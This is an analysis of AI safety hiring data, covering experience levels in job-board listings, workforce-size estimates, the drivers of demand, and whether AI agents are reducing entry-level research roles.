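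In July 2026, 80,000 Hours announced another change to the board's rules (*Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). It would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, and slightly widen its criteria for early-career jobs in those areas. The rules for AI jobs stayed the same, but the entry-level share of the whole board will be higher after July than before, even if no employer has changed its hiring.

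### Few adverts for people with no experience

80,000 Hours tags each role by the minimum experience required. In its AI postings for 2023 and 2024, junior roles (one to four years) and mid-career roles (five to nine) were far more common than entry-level or senior roles, and grew the most. Most of the growth in the monthly totals was therefore in jobs that a new graduate could not get.

The tags in the early 2026 list show a similar pattern. Barnes also published the tags for the board's 2025 biosecurity listings, which allows a comparison with a neighbouring field.

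| Minimum experience | AI roles, 20 February to 6 March 2026 | Biosecurity roles, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level, or entry-level to junior | 10 (17%) | 44 (15%) |
| Junior, or junior to mid-career | 20 (33%) | 100 (35%) |
| Mid-career | 16 (27%) | 73 (25%) |
| Senior, or mid-career to senior | 8 (13%) | 60 (21%) |
| Multiple levels | 6 (10%) | 10 (3%) |

Only four of the ten entry-level AI roles were full-time jobs. Three were at German universities: a doctoral position in Stuttgart, a research assistant position in Bonn and a postdoctoral position in Potsdam, which normally requires a doctorate. The fourth was a junior associate job at the AI Policy Network in Washington. The other six were fellowships and training programmes, such as LASR Labs and ARENA.

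If those two weeks were typical, the board lists around 90 full-time entry-level AI jobs a year, plus about 140 fellowships and courses, each with room for several people. Two weeks is a very short sample, and the figure for fellowships and courses is probably too high because early March is a busy time for summer programmes.

A job-seeker in biosecurity told Barnes that the tags can make a field seem to have more openings for beginners than it does. Many of the entry-level and junior opportunities she found were part-time projects for testing one's fit, or full-time jobs that asked for a master's degree or a PhD and were also open to senior candidates. Another reader asked how much experience the people hired had, since competition could push it well above the advertised minimum, but 80,000 Hours does not publish that information.

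The tags can also make a field look more closed to newcomers than it is, because some jobs tagged mid-career suit experienced people who are new to AI safety.

### The snapshot of 17 June 2026

The AIS Hiring Snapshot, a one-person project, took its data directly from employers' recruitment systems. Of its 69 roles, 46% had a senior title and 6%, or four jobs, were within reach of early-career applicants. Two more adverts for interns would have raised the early-career share to about 8%.

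Three employers account for most of the sample. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026), Goodfire, an interpretability company, had 24 of the 69 roles, the Center for AI Safety 15 and Apollo Research 12. UK AISI had six, Epoch AI five, METR three, and BlueDot and Eleos AI two each. Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research had not yet been added because their job pages were harder to read automatically. FAR.AI, Constellation and MATS were not on the roster at all. The sample therefore lacks some of the field's main employers, as well as the fellowships run by Constellation and MATS, which are two of the main ways for beginners to enter the field.

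AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) uses a clear but crude test. It counts a role as open to early-career applicants if the title contains a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the advert asks for two years' experience or less. Only 11 of the 69 adverts gave a number of years, and the median was four. A "Research Engineer" post that gives no number does not count, even if the employer would take a graduate, so the 6% is a minimum for that sample.

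The 46% is too high as a measure of the experience employers want, because the snapshot counts every "manager", "lead" or "principal" as senior. In the early 2026 list, 20 AI roles had a junior or junior-to-mid-career tag, and eight of those would count as senior by this rule, including an office manager in Cambridge and a community lead at BlueDot. About 40% of all 60 roles in that list were senior by title, compared with 13% by experience tag.

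The finding about beginners is better supported. Four of the 60 roles in the list (7%) were full-time entry-level jobs, close to the snapshot's 6% despite the different method and employers. The early-career share on Anthropic's job page was also nearly identical, according to the snapshot, although most jobs there are not in safety.

The June count covers a single day, so it cannot show a trend, but a later count includes a few of the same employers. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 27 open roles at Apollo (11), Epoch AI (9) and BlueDot (7), up from 19 in June. It also listed 17 at FAR.AI and 15 at Constellation, the two largest nonprofit recruiters on the page, neither of which was in the June count. The page does not show how many of these jobs were for beginners.

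### Checking against the size of the workforce

If the adverts reflect real growth, the number of people working in the field should have grown too. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, 300 in technical research and 100 in governance and other non-technical work. Its estimate for 2025 is about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work, an increase of about 700 people in three years.

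Over roughly the same time, the board posted more than 3,000 AI roles, or between four and five for each worker added. Postings normally outnumber added workers, because employers also advertise to replace people who leave and many jobs go to people already in the field. The board also lists work that McAleese largely left out, such as information security, which accounts for 683 of the 3,654 postings. Growth in postings is therefore a poor measure of growth in jobs.

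The increase of 700 may be too large, because McAleese's 2025 count included organisations that he had missed in 2022. He now puts growth at 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for non-technical staff, which implies a 2022 workforce of about 570 and an increase of about 530. But this method overstates past staff numbers and so underestimates growth, because it assumes that each organisation has always had its current number of staff. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The true increase could well lie between 530 and 700.

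Readers disagreed about the total as well. One noticed that McAleese's revisions always went upwards and suggested that his technical count might still be too low by 50% to 100%. In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought the non-technical figure was too high for some organisations. McAleese had counted all 25 people at the centre, though perhaps only a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI.

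The company figures look too low. McAleese counted 105 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including 20 in governance. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's column, reports that Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, about 200 of them at OpenAI. Using her number instead would raise the field's total from 1,100 to nearly 1,400. The summary notes that nobody has defined what counts as safety staff, so OpenAI's 200 may include people McAleese would have left out.

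The field is small even by the highest of these estimates. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 331,445 US adverts for AI development jobs in 2025. The 80,000 Hours board lists about one AI safety role worldwide for every 230 of those adverts. With so few roles, one employer's expansion can visibly change the yearly total.

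### ChatGPT and new public bodies

Advertised jobs rose throughout 2023 while the main philanthropic funders cut their AI safety spending by about 30%, so something other than philanthropy must have driven much of the rise. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious candidate. It attracted politicians, investors and job-seekers to AI within months, and governments and AI companies then began to recruit. The timing fits, but nobody has surveyed employers about why they opened posts that year.

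Demand for policy skills on the board rose after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024. 80,000 Hours points out that the rise coincided with its decision to rank AI governance and policy as its top career path. Part of the rise may have come from its staff looking harder for policy jobs after that.

Government hiring directly accounts for only part of the growth. Public institutions posted 386 of the 3,654 openings, or about 130 a year. The board's yearly total rose by about 500 between 2023 and 2024. Even if public institutions had posted nothing in 2023 and 130 roles in 2024, they would account for only about a quarter of that increase.

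New laws also create work outside government, as companies hire staff to comply with them and nonprofits try to shape them. Of the 890 postings with a policy tag, 678 were outside public institutions. Some of the public jobs created by new laws require far more experience than a beginner has. In March 2026, for example, New York's financial regulator advertised for a deputy director for responsible AI safety and education, the subject of the state's new AI law. The posting was tagged as requiring ten or more years' experience.

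The funding source is unknown for most postings. Six AI companies placed 18% of them, 53 nonprofits 12%, public institutions 11% and universities 6%. The other 53% came from employers outside these four groups, many of them small companies. Some of these employers rely on grants, others on investment or sales, so changes in the monthly total can't be precisely divided between donor funding and other sources.

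### Are AI agents replacing junior researchers?

AI agents can now write code and run experiments, which is much of what junior researchers do. The best evidence from within the field is Teichman's interviews for MATS Research. Some teams at AI companies told him that their way of working had completely changed in three years. Yet technical organisations still strongly preferred "iterators", people who quickly run experiments on an established research plan. In the comments, Teichman added that AI companies still wanted such people but admitted that AI would largely replace their skills within a few years.

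These are expectations about the future. No public data from 2026 show that AI safety employers have cut junior posts because of agents, and Teichman did not report any vacancies lost for that reason. Entry-level roles were already scarce on the 80,000 Hours board in 2023 and 2024, when agents were much weaker. The similar share in biosecurity, where much of the work is in laboratories, also suggests that agents are not the main cause. Agents could still have made the shortage worse since 2025, but detecting that would require a yearly series of entry-level adverts, which the board has not published.

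Figures for the whole US job market don't settle the question either. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that entry-level postings fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026 while senior ones rose by 14.7%. Agents replacing beginners could produce this pattern, but entry-level postings had been falling since 2022, before agents could do much of this work. Senior roles also made up 69% of software development postings in early 2026, compared with about 14% of all postings, so AI safety jobs may look senior partly because so many of them are in software.

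A simpler explanation is that employers ask for experience because they can get it. When Barnes wrote that well-qualified applicants often lack the particular background a role needs, one reader answered that an employer with 300 good applicants will choose whoever can deliver fastest with the least supervision, and has no reason to train anyone. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* supports this, reporting that hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. Not all of them insisted on a long career, and a few impressive projects could be enough. Recent fellowship graduates may have such projects, so some jobs advertised for experienced people may go to newcomers.
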